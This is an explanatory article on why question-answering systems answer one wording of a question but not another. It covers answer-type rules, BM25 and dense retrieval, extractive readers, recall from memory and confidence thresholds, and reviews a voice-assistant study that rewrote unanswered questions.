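# How the phrasing of a question affects whether a question-answering system answers it

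## What it means to ask the same question in different words

A question-answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, rather than a list of documents as a search engine would. Examples include voice assistants and chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. People can ask these systems the same question in many ways. Someone who wants to know the height of Mount Kenya may type "How high is Mount Kenya?" or "What is the elevation of Mount Kenya?", say "Mount Kenya is how high?" in the middle of a conversation, or mistype the name as "Mount Keyna". The *information need*, meaning what the person wants to know, is the same in each case, but the system receives only the words.

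Four outcomes are possible. A correct answer gives 5,199 metres, the height of the tallest peak. A wrong answer gives some other height, such as Kilimanjaro's 5,895 metres. An irrelevant answer, such as the distance from Nairobi, may be true but does not give the height. The system may also give no answer, either by declining, saying that it does not know, or returning nothing. A system sensitive to phrasing can answer correctly for one wording and produce any of the other three outcomes for another.

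### The stages between question and answer

A system goes through up to four stages to answer a question. *Question analysis* turns the words into a form that the rest of the system can use. In this example, it identifies the subject (Mount Kenya) and the kind of answer to expect (a length), and produces a query for the search component. *Retrieval* looks for texts or records that may hold the answer. *Reading* picks the answer out of them, though this stage is usually called *generation* when a language model writes the answer in its own words. In the final stage, the *decision to answer*, the system gives no answer if its confidence in the best candidate is too low.

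A system that searches text has all four stages in that order, and an early error is hard to correct later. If the search misses the page on Mount Kenya, careful reading won't help. A knowledge base instead stores facts as records, such as an entry for Mount Kenya with a field for elevation. Nearly all the difficulty is then in question analysis, which has to match "how high" to the field named "elevation". After that, retrieval is a lookup, and there is hardly anything left to read.

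Voice assistants first transcribe the spoken question and often pass the transcript to several answering systems at once. Faustini, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked with a large commercial assistant of this kind in *Answering Unanswered Questions through Semantic Reformulations in Spoken QA*. They count a question as answerable only if the system's confidence that it has retrieved a suitable answer is high enough, so a question can go unanswered even when the right text was available.

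In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component fetches passages and a language model answers after reading them. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave their models the top five passages for each question. The model can also use what it learned in training, so it may answer correctly even when the search found nothing useful, which makes it harder to tell which stage produced a correct answer. In *closed-book answering*, the model relies on training alone, without a search. Question analysis and generation happen in one computation with no visible boundary between them, and the decision whether to answer is visible only in the output, as a sentence like "I don't know".

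### Ways of rewording a question

Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, based their categories of query variation on queries that people had written. Crowd workers had read a short story about a need, such as wanting to buy a cheap small computer and wondering about the price, and then typed what they would search for. Each story drew an average of 57.7 different queries. Penha, Câmara and Hauff sorted pairs of these queries by what had changed, and found rewording, reordering, switches between full questions and bare keywords, and two kinds of change in meaning. They added misspelling themselves because the spelling in the collection had already been corrected.

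Typed searches leave out much of what happens in speech. Faustini and colleagues add disfluencies (false starts, self-corrections) and rambling clauses. They also divide questions into five types: questions that open with a wh-word or a phrase like "how much", yes-no questions, open "how" questions, requests that begin with a verb, and everything else. Cao and colleagues add register, by which they mean formality, politeness and ease of reading.

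| What changes | One wording | Another wording | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | cures for a bald spot | cures for baldness | Penha and colleagues |
| Word order | carotid cavernous fistula treatment | treatment carotid cavernous fistula | Penha and colleagues |
| Clause structure | how fine should onions be for pizza | I am chopping onions for a pizza dinner how fine should they be | Faustini and colleagues |
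| Wh-question to yes-no question | Where do box turtles live? | Do box turtles live in Japan? | Faustini and colleagues |
| Wh-question to request | What is the capital of Utah? | Tell me the capital of Utah. | request from Faustini and colleagues |
| Full question to keywords | how does zinc relate to wilson's disease | zinc wilson's disease | Penha and colleagues |
| Spelling | raspberry pi | raspeberry pi | Penha and colleagues |
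| Disfluency | do blueberries grow on trees | does strawberries no i mean blueberries grow on top of tree | Faustini and colleagues |
| Register | Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne? | Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious! | Cao and colleagues |

Real rewordings usually change several things at once. The chatty question about *Dolores Claiborne* also replaces "is the author of" with "wrote", takes the form of a yes-no question, and adds a sentence that has nothing to do with the book. The informal rewrites in that study were on average almost fourteen tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the originals. If a system does worse on them, the cause may be the informality, the length, or the extra words that the search component has to match.

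The table also contains a pair that does not belong with the others, because an answer to whether box turtles live in Japan gives less information than an answer to where they live.

### When two wordings are equivalent

Philosophers of language distinguish a sentence from the question it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry reports the view that a question is an abstract thing and an interrogative sentence is only its notation. Several leading theories identify a question by its set of possible answers. On these theories, "How high is Mount Kenya?" and "What is the elevation of Mount Kenya?" express the same question if any statement that answers one also answers the other. This is true if "how high" means height above sea level, as "elevation" normally does, but it could also mean height above the surrounding land.

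Two questions can also be related through their answers without being the same. In *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering*, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) say that one question entails another if every answer to the second also answers the first, fully or in part. They wanted to match long health questions from the public with short ones that already had answers. In one example, a 75-year-old describes years of ringing in the ears and asks for the latest news on it. An answer to the matching question, "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", fully answers the long one. In another, someone asks how to help two ailing parents with care and what financial help exists for people on fixed incomes. The match is a question about resources for Alzheimer's caregivers, and its answer covers only part of what the person asked.

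Such a relation can run one way only, so equivalence demands more: every complete answer to either question must be a complete answer to the other. The word "complete" matters. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, use the example of "Who is going to the party?" and "Is John going to the party?" A full guest list settles whether John is going, whereas "Yes, John is going" leaves the rest of the list open. If partial answers counted, each question would answer the other and the difference between them would vanish. (Logicians draw the arrow the other way round: for them the question about all the guests entails the question about John.)

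Changing the question type can also add an assumption. Faustini and colleagues rewrite "Do any universities in Germany offer degree programs taught in English?" as a question that begins "Which universities in Germany". The rewrite is a different question because it assumes that some universities offer such programs, while the original can be correctly answered "no" if none do. The rewrite is probably still an improvement for a person choosing a university.

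By the same reasoning, "Is the vaccine safe?" and "Should I get the vaccine?" are different questions, although they share a topic, some words and, very often, the answer "yes". A doctor can say yes to the first and no to the second when the patient has already had the vaccine or is allergic to one of its ingredients. One such case is enough to show that the questions express different needs, so a system that answers them differently may be right.

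Researchers who test thousands of questions cannot examine each pair this closely, so they use rougher checks. For a question-answering contest in 2000, NIST, the US standards institute, had its assessors reword questions without seeing the answers. The assessors tried to keep the same meaning and use natural phrasing, and they produced 193 variants of 54 original questions. Even careful people can change the meaning slightly when they reword a question. One variant of "Who was Jane Goodall?" was "What made Jane Goodall famous?", but "a British primatologist" answers the original much better than the variant.

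Cao and colleagues, who had a language model write most of their variants, judge whether two wordings ask the same question by whether a human annotator would assign both the same reference answer. The test is practical but loose, because different questions can share an answer. The answer to both "What is the capital of France?" and "Where were the 2024 Summer Olympics?" is Paris. One of their own examples shows how a rewrite can change what information is requested. The original reads "complex carbohydrates are stored in animals in the form of", and the answer is "glycogen". The polite version asks how animals store them, and "in the liver and muscles" would be a fair reply. In a manual check of 250 rewrites, 94.67% kept the original answer.

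*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A language model judged whether the two wordings were interchangeable, carried the same assumptions and could receive the same answer. A second program checked whether each wording implied the other, and the researchers kept only the pairs that passed both checks. Five annotators looked at about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements agreed with the automatic ones in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of questions. A few pairs in every hundred may therefore ask for different things. If rewording changes 2% of the answers in a test, these faulty pairs could be the reason, but they could hardly explain a change of 20%.

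Without such checks, rewording changes the meaning much more often. When Penha and colleagues replaced a word with a synonym from the electronic dictionary WordNet, only 37% of the resulting queries on one test collection and 36% on another passed a manual check. People also change the meaning when they word queries differently. In queries that crowd workers wrote from the same story, 43% of the changes that the researchers labelled altered the meaning. These changes narrowed or widened the query or moved to another aspect of the topic, as from "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" to "signs of spider bite". The labels are somewhat uncertain, since the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

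### Kinds of failure and how to count them

When a system answers correctly under only one of two equivalent wordings, it has usually failed in one of three main ways. In a *retrieval failure*, the system does not find the text or record that holds the answer, or ranks it too low to reach the next stage. In a *comprehension failure*, the system has the text but misreads the question or picks the wrong detail. For example, an article on Mount Kenya will list several summits, and a system asked for the mountain's height might return the 4,985 metres of Point Lenana, a lower peak popular with hikers. A *recall failure* occurs in language models that answer from memory, when the model gives the correct 5,199 metres under one wording but not under another. The outcome alone rarely reveals which failure occurred, since any of them can lead to "I don't know".

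Some measures show more of this than others. The *answer rate* is the share of questions that get any answer, right or wrong, so a system can raise it by guessing more. *Answer relevance* is a human judgement of how well the answer meets the original need. Faustini and colleagues score it as 0 for irrelevant, 1 for related and 2 for exact. *Accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly. Faghih and colleagues grade factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so they count unanswered questions separately from wrong answers.

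*Recall at k* measures only the search. It is usually the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. Cao and colleagues describe it as the fraction of retrieved documents that contain the answer, which, taken literally, is a different score. Under either definition, a passage can count as a success because it contains the right string by accident. If the question is about the height of Mount Kenya, for example, a passage about an aircraft at 5,199 metres would count.

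None of these figures follows a single question from one wording to the next. A *flip* is a change in the grade of an answer when only the wording changes, and the *flip rate* is the share of questions where that happens. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and the same wording asked twice may then get two answers, so Faghih and colleagues switched this randomness off. Here are the grades from an imaginary test of five questions in two equivalent wordings:

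| Question | First wording | Second wording | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of Mount Kenya | correct | correct | no |
| Author of *Dolores Claiborne* | correct | correct | no |
| Capital of Utah | correct | incorrect | yes |
| Where box turtles live | incorrect | correct | yes |
| When the Japanese river otter became extinct | no answer | no answer | no |

Accuracy is 60% (three out of five) and the answer rate is 80% in both columns, but two of the five grades changed with the wording, a flip rate of 40%. The totals don't show these changes because the loss on Utah and the gain on the turtles cancel out.

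Published flip rates do not all use the same denominator. Faghih and colleagues compare the grade of the original wording with the most common grade across all the wordings of a question, and call the share of questions where the two differ the *mismatch rate*. They use "flip rate" for two narrower figures: the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording that become incorrect when reworded, and the share of the rest that become correct. If the second column is taken as the reworded result, these rates are one in three and one in two.

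Researchers also count the questions that a system answers correctly in at least one wording (four of the five here) and those it answers correctly in every wording (two). Both counts depend on how many wordings the researchers try, because adding a wording can only raise the first count or lower the second.

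## How a change of wording breaks each stage

The stages of a question-answering system use the words of a question in different ways, so a rewording that doesn't affect one stage can make another fail. A search component that only counts words will treat "How high is Mount Kenya?" and "Mount Kenya is how high?" alike, because they contain the same words. A program that uses the opening words to work out what kind of answer to look for may handle only the first.

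### Predicting the kind of answer

Question-answering systems of the early 2000s usually began by predicting the *answer type*, the kind of thing the answer has to be, such as a person, a date or a length. As Metzler and Croft (2004) describe in *Analysis of Statistical Question Classification for Fact-based Questions*, a program labels the names, dates and quantities in the retrieved passages, and the system keeps only candidates of the predicted type. For "How high is Mount Kenya?" the type is a length, so the system keeps "5,199 metres" and discards "1899", the year of the first recorded ascent. If it predicts a date instead, it discards the right answer.

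Many systems predicted the answer type with hand-written rules. Li and Roth, in *Learning Question Classifiers*, quote some from an earlier system. If a question starts with "who" or "whom", the answer is a person, and if it starts with "where", a location. If it contains "which" or "what", the main noun determines the type. Agichtein, Lawrence and Gravano (2001), in *Learning Search Engine Specific Query Transformations for Question Answering*, also sorted questions by how they began, with patterns such as "what" followed by "is", "are" or "does".

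Moving the question word to the end breaks rules like these. The rule for persons matches "Who first climbed Mount Kenya?" but not "The first person to climb Mount Kenya was who?" Similarly, a pattern that requires "what is" at the start doesn't match "The elevation of Mount Kenya is what?" The "what" rule that Li and Roth quote accepts the word anywhere, but it still needs a noun that reveals the type, so someone must have told the system that elevations and altitudes are lengths.

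Some questions contain no noun for the kind of thing wanted. Li and Roth give five ways of asking about the sights of Reims, including "What tourist attractions are there in Reims?" and "What is worth seeing in Reims?" Both have places as answers and start with "what", but only the first contains such a noun, "attractions".

Their solution was a classifier trained on labelled questions. It used words and grammatical features from the whole question, along with lists of words with related meanings, and assigned 89.3% of 1,000 test questions to the correct type out of 50 narrow types. In a working system, it could pass on up to five types when it was unsure, which makes the filter less likely to discard the right answer.

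Metzler and Croft trained a separate classifier for each question word, because a word like "when" or "who" is a strong clue to the answer. Rewording a question can therefore send it to a different classifier. "How high is Mount Kenya?" goes to the "how" classifier, "What is the elevation of Mount Kenya?" to the "what" classifier, and "Tell me the elevation of Mount Kenya" to a third, for questions with no recognised question word. The three were trained on different examples, so they may disagree. Metzler and Croft's data included similar rewordings from NIST's contest questions, which paired "What is the tallest mountain?" with "Name the highest mountain."

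Hand-written rules can do much better than these early examples. In *High Accuracy Rule-based Question Classification using Question Syntax and Semantics*, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee (2016) used sentence structure to pick out the relevant words, and their rules classified 97.2% of questions correctly. So the weakness lies in small sets of rules that depend on the opening words. But this accuracy is for separate questions and does not measure how often two wordings of the same question receive the same type.

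Systems built on large language models generally have no separate answer-type filter. They send the question to the search component either unchanged or rewritten by a model, so the wording affects the search instead.

### Matching words

The oldest kind of search still in wide use scores a document by the words that it shares with the question. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, call BM25 the dominant formula of this kind in modern search systems. They use the version from the open-source search library Lucene, as does Lù (2024), in *BM25S*. For a question q and a document d, the score is a sum over the words t of the question:

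score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × len(d) / avglen) )

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

f(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, len(d) is the document's length in words, and avglen is the average document length in the collection. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. IDF, or *inverse document frequency*, is large for rare words and close to zero for words found in almost every document. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents.

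Rewording matters most when f(t, d) = 0, meaning that the question word t does not occur in the document d. The word then adds nothing to the document's score, even if the document uses words with a similar meaning. This mismatch between the words of a question and the words of the text that answers it is called the *lexical gap*.

Suppose that a collection holds only two documents, each eight words long:

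- Document A: "Mount Kenya has an elevation of 5,199 metres."
- Document B: "Hikers on Mount Kenya often meet high winds."

This example uses the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, and the search ignores function words in the question, such as "how", "is" and "of". Both documents are of average length, so any word that occurs once adds its IDF times 1/(1 + 1.2), or 0.455, to the score. "Mount" and "Kenya" occur in both documents and have an IDF of ln 1.2, or 0.182. "High" and "elevation" occur in one document each and have an IDF of ln 2, or 0.693.

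| Question | Score of A, which has the answer | Score of B, which does not |
|---|---|---|
| How high is Mount Kenya? | 0.083 + 0.083 = 0.17 | 0.083 + 0.083 + 0.315 = 0.48 |
| What is the elevation of Mount Kenya? | 0.083 + 0.083 + 0.315 = 0.48 | 0.083 + 0.083 = 0.17 |

One word reverses the ranking. If the system passes on only the top document, the first wording produces a retrieval failure.

In a large collection, "high" and "elevation" also differ in weight. If "high" occurs in 100,000 of a million passages and "elevation" in 2,000, their IDFs are 2.30 and 6.21, so a match on "elevation" counts for almost three times as much. Even when a passage contains both words, a question that uses "elevation" distinguishes it better from other passages.

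The effects of other rewordings on BM25 follow directly from its formula. Word order has no effect because BM25 adds up a score for each word. A misspelled name adds nothing to the score of a document that spells it correctly, so "How high is Mount Keyna?" leaves the search with "high" and "mount", which fit passages about many mountains. Extra words can also do harm. Adding "I'm kinda curious" raises the score of passages containing "curious", which may well be rarer than "high" and so count for more.

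Search engines reduce some of these effects with *stemming*, which cuts words down to a common root so that "mountains" matches "mountain". Lù compared searches with and without it on fifteen collections. With function words removed in both cases, stemming raised the average ranking score from 38.4 to 39.7 out of 100. The largest gain, from 74.8 to 80.4, was on a collection of duplicate questions from the website Quora, where the task is to find other wordings of a question. But stemming only matches forms of the same word, so it can't connect "high" with "elevation".

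Agichtein and colleagues observed that the best answer to a question may share only one or two words with it. Yang and colleagues had a language model add likely missing vocabulary to both documents and questions before a single BM25 search. Across ten test collections, their system scored higher on average than the embedding systems they compared it with. This suggests that much of BM25's trouble comes from missing words and that its scoring rule works well.

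### Comparing vectors

Embedding retrieval can match texts that share no words. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, called a vector or *embedding*, and another does the same for each passage. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used vectors of 768 numbers and measured the match between question and passage by their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, so only the question needs encoding when somebody asks it.

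Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a sentence about an actor "portraying the villain Sauron". BM25 can't match "bad guy" to "villain", but an encoder trained on many texts can give the two terms similar effects on the vectors it produces. It can do the same for "how high" and "elevation".

The encoders learn this from pairs of questions and passages. For each training question q, with a right passage p⁺ and several wrong passages p⁻, training reduces the quantity

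L = −ln( exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻))) )

where sim is the inner product. The loss is small when the right passage scores well above the wrong ones. Karpukhin and colleagues included among the wrong passages one that BM25 had ranked highly for the question although it lacked the answer. Training therefore penalised the model for rewarding shared words alone.

Karpukhin and colleagues compared their system with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. On questions taken from Google searches, the top twenty passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with their system and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, whose questions annotators wrote while looking at the passage, with 68.8% against 63.2%. The researchers suspect that the annotators reused the passage's words, which would help BM25. They also note that the SQuAD questions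 came from only about 500 articles, which may have made them poor training material, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared words.

The loss only trains the encoder to score each training question's own passage above the others. It doesn't compare two wordings of the same question, so the encoder can map a wording unlike any in training to a different part of the vector space. The encoder also represents the whole question as one vector, which can therefore depend on politeness, chatter and sentence form as well as on the subject.

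A made-up example with two numbers per vector shows how a change of style can alter the ranking. The passage with Mount Kenya's height is (0.8, 0.6), and a passage about its weather is (0.6, 0.8). If the plain question is encoded as (1.0, 0.2), the height passage scores 0.92 and the weather passage 0.76. If a chatty version is encoded as (0.5, 0.8), the scores are 0.88 and 0.94. The height passage's score falls by only 0.04, but the passage now ranks second.

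A misspelling can change a question's embedding because it changes the *subword pieces* the encoder receives. Many language models split text into units from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer strings into fragments. "Information" may be a single unit, while "infromation" becomes "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". "Kenya" is common enough to have its own unit, but "Keyna" may become "key" and "na", so the encoder starts from "key", an ordinary English word unrelated to East Africa.

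A typo disrupts dense retrieval less completely than BM25, because the remaining word pieces and the rest of the question still contribute. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) reports that a retriever trained to cope with typos did better than an ordinary one given the question with the mistyped words deleted. It attributes this to some typos leaving enough of a word's pieces intact for the model to recover the meaning. A typo should therefore do most harm when it breaks up the word that identifies the subject. In the same tests, typos in the most informative words did hurt the ordinary retriever more than typos in content words generally.

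Embeddings have their own weakness with rare terms. Yang and colleagues argue that a single vector dilutes specialist vocabulary, while BM25 gives it a heavy weight. Word matching could therefore work better for a question that names Batian, the highest peak of Mount Kenya, and embeddings could work better for one about "the top of the mountain". Some systems add the two scores together for this reason, though both methods may fail on a question that is both vague and misspelled.

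### Choosing the answer in a passage

A typical *extractive reader*, a model that copies its answer from the text, takes the question and passage as one input and predicts where the answer begins and ends. Ideally, the prediction depends on what the passage says about the thing asked for. But training can also reward the shortcut of favouring a phrase of the right type that appears near words from the question. This shortcut gives the correct answer in many training passages, so training on them doesn't require the model to learn more.

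A system might be given this invented passage: "Point Lenana, a high peak popular with hikers, reaches 4,985 metres. The mountain's greatest elevation is 5,199 metres, at Batian." If the question is "What is the elevation of Mount Kenya?", the shortcut of matching words leads to 5,199, because "elevation" appears beside it. If the question is "How high is Mount Kenya?", the shortcut leads to 4,985, because "high" appears in the first sentence. The same passage contains the answer in both cases, so this is a comprehension failure.

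The same habit can also make a reader seem unaffected by rewording. In *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?*, Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues (2020) tested follow-up questions from conversations, which often make no sense alone. For example, after being told that Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA, a person might ask "When?" Annotators rewrote such questions in full, as in "When was DNA discovered?" Vakulenko and colleagues gave both versions to a reader that already had the right passage, and to a search system that had to rank passages from a large collection.

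When the reader got the full version of a rewritten question right, it also gave the exact answer to the incomplete version in 77% of cases (1,695 of 2,196). When the search system got the full version right, it put a relevant passage first for the incomplete version in only 21% of cases (18 of 85). The reader also answered 301 questions exactly in the incomplete version but not in the full one.

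An incomplete question leaves out information, so it is not a paraphrase, and the reader's passage supplied much of what was missing. But the experiment does show how little of the question a reader may need. If a passage contains only one date and the question is "When?", the reader can simply pick that date. Such a reader will pass many rewording tests without understanding either wording, and its weakness will show only when the passage contains several possible dates or heights.

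A language model in a RAG system doesn't have to copy its answer from a passage and may combine several, but it can still give the wrong height for the mountain. When the model answers without retrieved passages, the effect of wording depends on how it recalls facts from its training.

### Recalling a fact without a search

In closed-book answering, a language model builds the answer piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece of text from all the text before it. The question's wording is part of that text, so it serves as the cue for recall. The model has no separate record for Mount Kenya that every wording leads to.

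Suppose a model's training texts mostly gave Mount Kenya's height in tables and encyclopedia entries, after the word "elevation", while travel pages that used "how high" were mostly about Kilimanjaro. When asked for Mount Kenya's elevation, the model might give the correct answer, 5,199 metres, a probability of 0.60 and Kilimanjaro's 5,895 metres 0.25. When asked "How high is Mount Kenya?", it might give them 0.40 and 0.45. (These probabilities are invented, and real models spread an answer over several pieces.) A model that always picks the most likely continuation would answer the first question correctly and the second wrongly, even though the right answer still had a probability of 0.40.

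On this account, recall failures should be most common for facts that training texts rarely mention, or mention in only one wording, because facts that appear in many wordings have many cues. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may also restate the question, which would supply a second cue and could help it recall a fact that the first cue did not trigger. A later section covers the evidence for recall failures, which comes from tests of language models without search.

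### Deciding whether to answer

Suppose a system answers only when its best candidate has a confidence score of at least 0.60. For "What is the elevation of Mount Kenya?" the best candidate is 5,199 metres with a score of 0.64, so the system answers. For "How high is Mount Kenya?" it finds the same correct answer, but the score is 0.57, so it doesn't answer.

The drop of 0.07 could come from any earlier stage. It may not reflect a real difference in the evidence, because some scores depend on the wording even when the passage is equally good. In the million-passage example above, a match on "elevation" adds 2.82 points to a BM25 score, while a match on "high" adds 1.05. A passage that contains both words would therefore score higher when the question uses "elevation" than when it uses "high", and a fixed threshold on the raw score could accept the passage for the first wording and reject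 it for the second.

Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would recover the missing answer, but it would also apply to every other question. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, including both wordings about Mount Kenya, the top-scoring candidates are correct at scores of 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.57, and wrong at 0.61, 0.58, 0.56, 0.41 and 0.30.

| Threshold | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Answer rate |
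|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 adds one correct answer and two wrong ones. The answer rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the share of given answers that are correct falls from 80% to 62.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use, because a wrong height for a mountain is a small nuisance, while a wrong dose of medicine could be dangerous.

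Chatbots that answer from memory may also decline a question under one wording and answer it under another, because they generate "I don't know" like any other text, with a probability that depends on the question's wording.

### What each mechanism predicts

These mechanisms lead to different expectations about which rewordings should matter and what the failures should look like.

| Mechanism | Rewordings that should matter most | Rewordings that should matter little | Expected failure |
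|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-type rules | moving or dropping the question word | a synonym that the rules do not use | an answer of the wrong kind, or none |
| BM25 | synonyms, misspelled names, added rare words | a change of word order | the right passage missing or ranked low |
| Embedding retrieval | unfamiliar styles, typos that break up key words | common synonyms | the right passage slipping down the ranking |
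| Word-overlap shortcut in reading | words that also stand beside a rival detail | most changes, if only one detail fits | a wrong detail of the right kind |
| Recall from memory | forms rare in training texts about that fact | most changes, if the fact is widely repeated | a wrong answer or "I don't know" |
| Answer threshold | anything that lowers the score slightly | changes far from the threshold | no answer, with a correct candidate in hand |

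BM25 ignores word order, so if a system searches only with BM25 and reordering the question changes the result, the cause must be another stage. The effect of a synonym is harder to trace because it could come from the search, the reader or the threshold. Researchers can separate these by giving the system the right passage with both wordings. If the difference disappears, the search was probably at fault. If the system still gives a wrong detail, the problem was probably the reader. If it gives no answer, researchers need the rejected candidate and its score, which the makers of commercial assistants can see in their logs but outside testers usually can't.

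## Answer rates and relevance in deployed assistants

Faustini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, used the logs of a product they call only "a leading voice assistant" to compare the questions it answered with those it left unanswered. They then tested whether rewriting an unanswered question would get it answered. Outside researchers, who don't have such logs, put questions to Alexa, Google or ChatGPT as a customer would and record the responses.

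### Ten million questions to a voice assistant

For the log analysis, Faustini and colleagues drew a large random sample of answered questions and another of unanswered ones, 10 million different questions in all. They worked from text transcripts, so they did not study speech recognition errors. They calculated simple properties of each question and correlated them with whether the assistant had answered. A negative correlation means that questions with more of the property were less likely to get an answer. They measured word rarity with the IDF weight that BM25 also uses.

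| Property of the question | Correlation with being answered |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | −0.25 |
| Total rarity of its words | −0.30 |
| Average rarity of its words | −0.13 |
| Variety of words (few repetitions) | +0.12 |

These correlations are weak. When squared, they imply that length accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether a question got an answer, and total rarity for about 9%. The two also overlap, because every extra word adds to the total rarity. The average rarity per word has a much smaller correlation. Questions with repeated words did slightly worse, which Faustini and colleagues think is because people tend to repeat themselves when they stumble and correct what they said.

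The type of question mattered too. Questions opening with a wh-word or a phrase like "how much" made up a smaller share of the unanswered sample than of the answered one, by 10.4 percentage points. Yes-no questions made up a larger share, by 8.5 points. The differences for the other types were all under three points. (One sentence in the paper has the wh-result backwards, but it contradicts the paper's own table and its argument that wh-questions are easier to answer.)

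Amazon did not disclose the sizes of the two groups, so outsiders cannot calculate how often yes-no questions fail. The correlations also do not isolate the effect of wording, since people ask long questions partly because they want to know something specific. One example in the paper, a long question full of rare words, is about the price of a wheel for a 2005 Volvo S80. Answering a shorter paraphrase would still require a source that lists that wheel. Yes-no questions likewise tend to be about particular claims, and there may be no text that addresses those claims directly.

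Experts also examined the failures and identified seven causes that rewriting might remove. Each contributed to a significant share of failures, but the exact figures are confidential.

| Cause | Question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Disfluency or faulty grammar | are bill pullman have a son | does bill pullman have a son |
| Lexical gap | how to store honey so it doesn't get weird | how to keep honey fresh |
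| Complex sentence structure | my hamburger patty is in the fridge for four days should i throw it | how long can hamburger patty be refrigerated |
| Yes-no form | Is Sherlock Holmes a real person? | Who is Sherlock Holmes? |
| False assumption | was winston churchill's mother an american nurse | who was winston churchill's mother |
| Too much specificity | what is the maximum salary of a plumber in san francisco | what is the income of a plumber in california |
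| Irrelevant detail | … pet dog was playing in the park and ate a rat is that safe | what happens if a dog eats a rat |

Only some of these problems are strictly about phrasing. The two questions about honey mean the same thing, as do the two about Bill Pullman. But a plumber's income in California is different from a plumber's maximum salary in San Francisco, and someone who asks for the San Francisco maximum may have no use for the California figure.

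### Rewriting a million unanswered questions

Faustini and colleagues then trained a small language model to rewrite questions in three ways. *Repair* removes false starts and repetitions, corrects grammar and replaces colloquial words with more formal ones. *Wh-transformation* restructures a question to open with a wh-phrase, as in the Sherlock Holmes example. *Generalization* drops conditions or replaces specific terms with broader ones. The last two operations include repair, and the model can also apply both in sequence.

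The model learned repair and wh-transformation from 1.2 million pairs of badly formed and well-formed questions. It then trained on 3,851 voice questions that annotators had rewritten by hand. All its examples of generalization came from this second set.

For the main test, the researchers took a random sample of a million unanswered questions, rewrote them and sent the rewrites to the same question-answering system. Annotators judged a small sample of the answers against the original question, so an answer that answered only the rewritten question did not count as exact.

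| Rewrite | Answer rate | Irrelevant | Related | Exact | Exact answers as a share of all the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9.41% | 26% | 15% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Wh-transformation | 13.18% | 36% | 18% | 46% | 6.1% |
| Generalization | 14.34% | 29% | 22% | 49% | 7.0% |
| Wh-transformation, then generalization | 17.92% | 26% | 25% | 48% | 8.6% |
| Any rewrite that gets an answer | 24.15% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

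The paper's most prominent figure, 24.15%, only means that the assistant gave some reply to at least one rewrite. Running every rewrite would also have been too slow for a live assistant. The gains in exact answers are smaller and differ less between methods. Wh-transformation followed by generalization got almost twice as many answers as repair did, but only about one and a half times as many exact answers.

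Generalizing a question changes the information need, so it reveals little about the effect of phrasing. In one example, "Do poisonous pythons live in Miami?" becomes "Do snakes live in Florida?" The answer to the rewrite is yes, but the answer to the original is no, because pythons have no venom. Wh-transformation can also change the need. The model turned a question about whether sugar hurts your teeth into one about why it does, and "is aspartame safe?" into one about its health risks.

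Repair is therefore the best guide to how many answers are lost because of phrasing alone. It led to exact answers for about 5.5% of the questions, or some 55,000 of the million. The question-answering system was the same before and after, so it could already have answered these questions if they had been worded differently. The test is inconclusive for the other 94.5%, because the system may have lacked the answer or needed a rewording that the model did not produce.

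Even repair doesn't always preserve a question's meaning. One example in the annotators' instructions turns a question about where to "get a booze after 11 pm" into one about which shops have beer for sale at that hour, which excludes bars and drinks other than beer. In a human check, 80% of repairs kept the intent and followed the repair rules, though some of the rest had only changed the type of question. The 5.5% is also an extrapolation. The annotators rated at most 250 questions for each kind of rewrite, with equal numbers of each question type, whereas the million questions followed the mix in real traffic.

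Every question in the test had already failed to get an answer, so rewriting could only help. The test therefore can't show how many answered questions would have lost their answers if people had worded them differently. Comparing the rewrites does give a hint of such losses. For 3.2% of the million questions, repair alone got an answer but wh-transformation did not, even though the wh-form was supposed to be easier. These questions made up about a third of repair's successes.

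The study also did not test rewrites that changed the wording without trying to improve it. If the assistant's best candidate answer was just below the threshold for answering, almost any change to the question might have raised it above. Some of repair's gains may have arisen this way. They would still be effects of wording, but they wouldn't show that the original question was badly worded. Shortening alone does not explain the results, because wh-transformation got more answers than repair even though it shortened questions less (by 4.7% on average, compared with 9.9%).

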